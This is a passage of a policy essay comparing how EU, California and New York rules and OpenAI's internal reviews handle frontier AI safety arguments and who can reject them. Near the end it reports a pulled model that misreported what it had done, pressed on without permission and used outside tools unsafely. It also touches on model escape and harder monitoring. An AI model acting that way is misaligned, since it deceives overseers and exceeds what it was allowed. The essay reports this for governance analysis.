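The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to asking for a safety case. Signing it is voluntary, but doing so gives developers a way to comply with mandatory duties under the EU's AI Act. A developer that signs must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It must also search for other risks through a structured process. It must define in advance the level of each risk it will accept, with a safety margin for uncertainty, and may go ahead only if it determines that the risks are acceptable.

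This procedure deals with an unresolved hazard by having the developer search for other risks, because the list may be incomplete, and include a safety margin for what it doesn't know. But the developer chooses the margin and makes the determination itself, so a company could satisfy the procedure with a weak argument unless somebody checked it.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) relies on disclosure. Large developers must publish and follow a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risks, and summarise their assessments when they release a new frontier model. They must also report serious incidents to the state and must not make false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The law doesn't set an acceptable level of risk or stop a developer from releasing a model with an unresolved hazard.

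SB 53 also defines catastrophic risks as "foreseeable and material" ones that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1bn of property in a single incident. This excludes hazards that nobody could have foreseen. The incident has to involve expert help with weapons of mass destruction, certain crimes or cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from its developer's or user's control. The last category is broad enough to include many surprises, but the Hugging Face break-in would still have been far too small to meet the definition.

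New York and Illinois have their own measures on frontier AI, the RAISE Act and SB 315. The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have gone further than California's SB 53 by forbidding large developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. An open hazard could then have been a legal reason not to release a model. The governor negotiated amendments that removed this prohibition and brought the law much closer to SB 53.

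OpenAI has tried to meet the European and Californian rules with one document, its Frontier Governance Framework, which uses "systemic" for both California's catastrophic risks and the EU's systemic ones. When announcing it, OpenAI (2026) said that its Preparedness Framework remains the foundation and includes practices that go beyond what the law requires. The company has also asked for stricter law. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, calls for mandatory national safety requirements based on what models can do and promises support for state laws until Congress acts.

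### Who can reject a safety argument

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, recommends which safeguards a model needs. The company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. This gives the final say to people who also answer for the company's revenue, although the committee can in principle restrain them. In its November account of its new reviews, OpenAI says its judgements "may be reviewed" with the advisory group, but does not promise that they will be.

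Outside the companies, METR can publish its disagreement with Anthropic but can't stop a release. California's attorney general can seek penalties from a developer that breaks its own framework or misleads the public, but has no power under SB 53 to approve or refuse a model. The European Commission, by contrast, can require a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. It has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since August 2026.

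No regulator appears to have publicly rejected a frontier developer's safety argument by early December 2026. The clearest refusal came from a developer, OpenAI, which cancelled the release of its own model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi), relays a Wall Street Journal interview with OpenAI's head of safety systems, who said the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, pressed ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools when this might be unsafe.

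This shows that an internal review can stop a release, at least when the test results are bad. It is less clear what a review would do if the tests were inconclusive, as they usually are for an open hazard. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the cancellation as part of the normal course of business, because users would not have liked the model. If so, there were both commercial and safety reasons to cancel, which made the decision easier than many future ones will be.

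Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by early 2027. It could give reviewers a shared understanding of what makes a safety argument sufficient. It could reject a founder's argument only if the founders gave it that power over themselves.

OpenAI's latest proposal would at least give such a body a regular occasion to judge. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, want developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to exceed an agreed capability limit. They would base the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. For the first limit, they would focus on whether people can still monitor the model, because OpenAI has found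 that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable.

A general measure has an advantage over a threshold for each danger, because a sharp improvement in a model would trigger a review and require a new argument even if nobody could say what was dangerous about the model. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity figures are hard to compare between companies and don't capture the improvement that models get from reasoning step by step. OpenAI's published figures come from its internal code, so outsiders can't check them. The proposal also leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what part governments would play.
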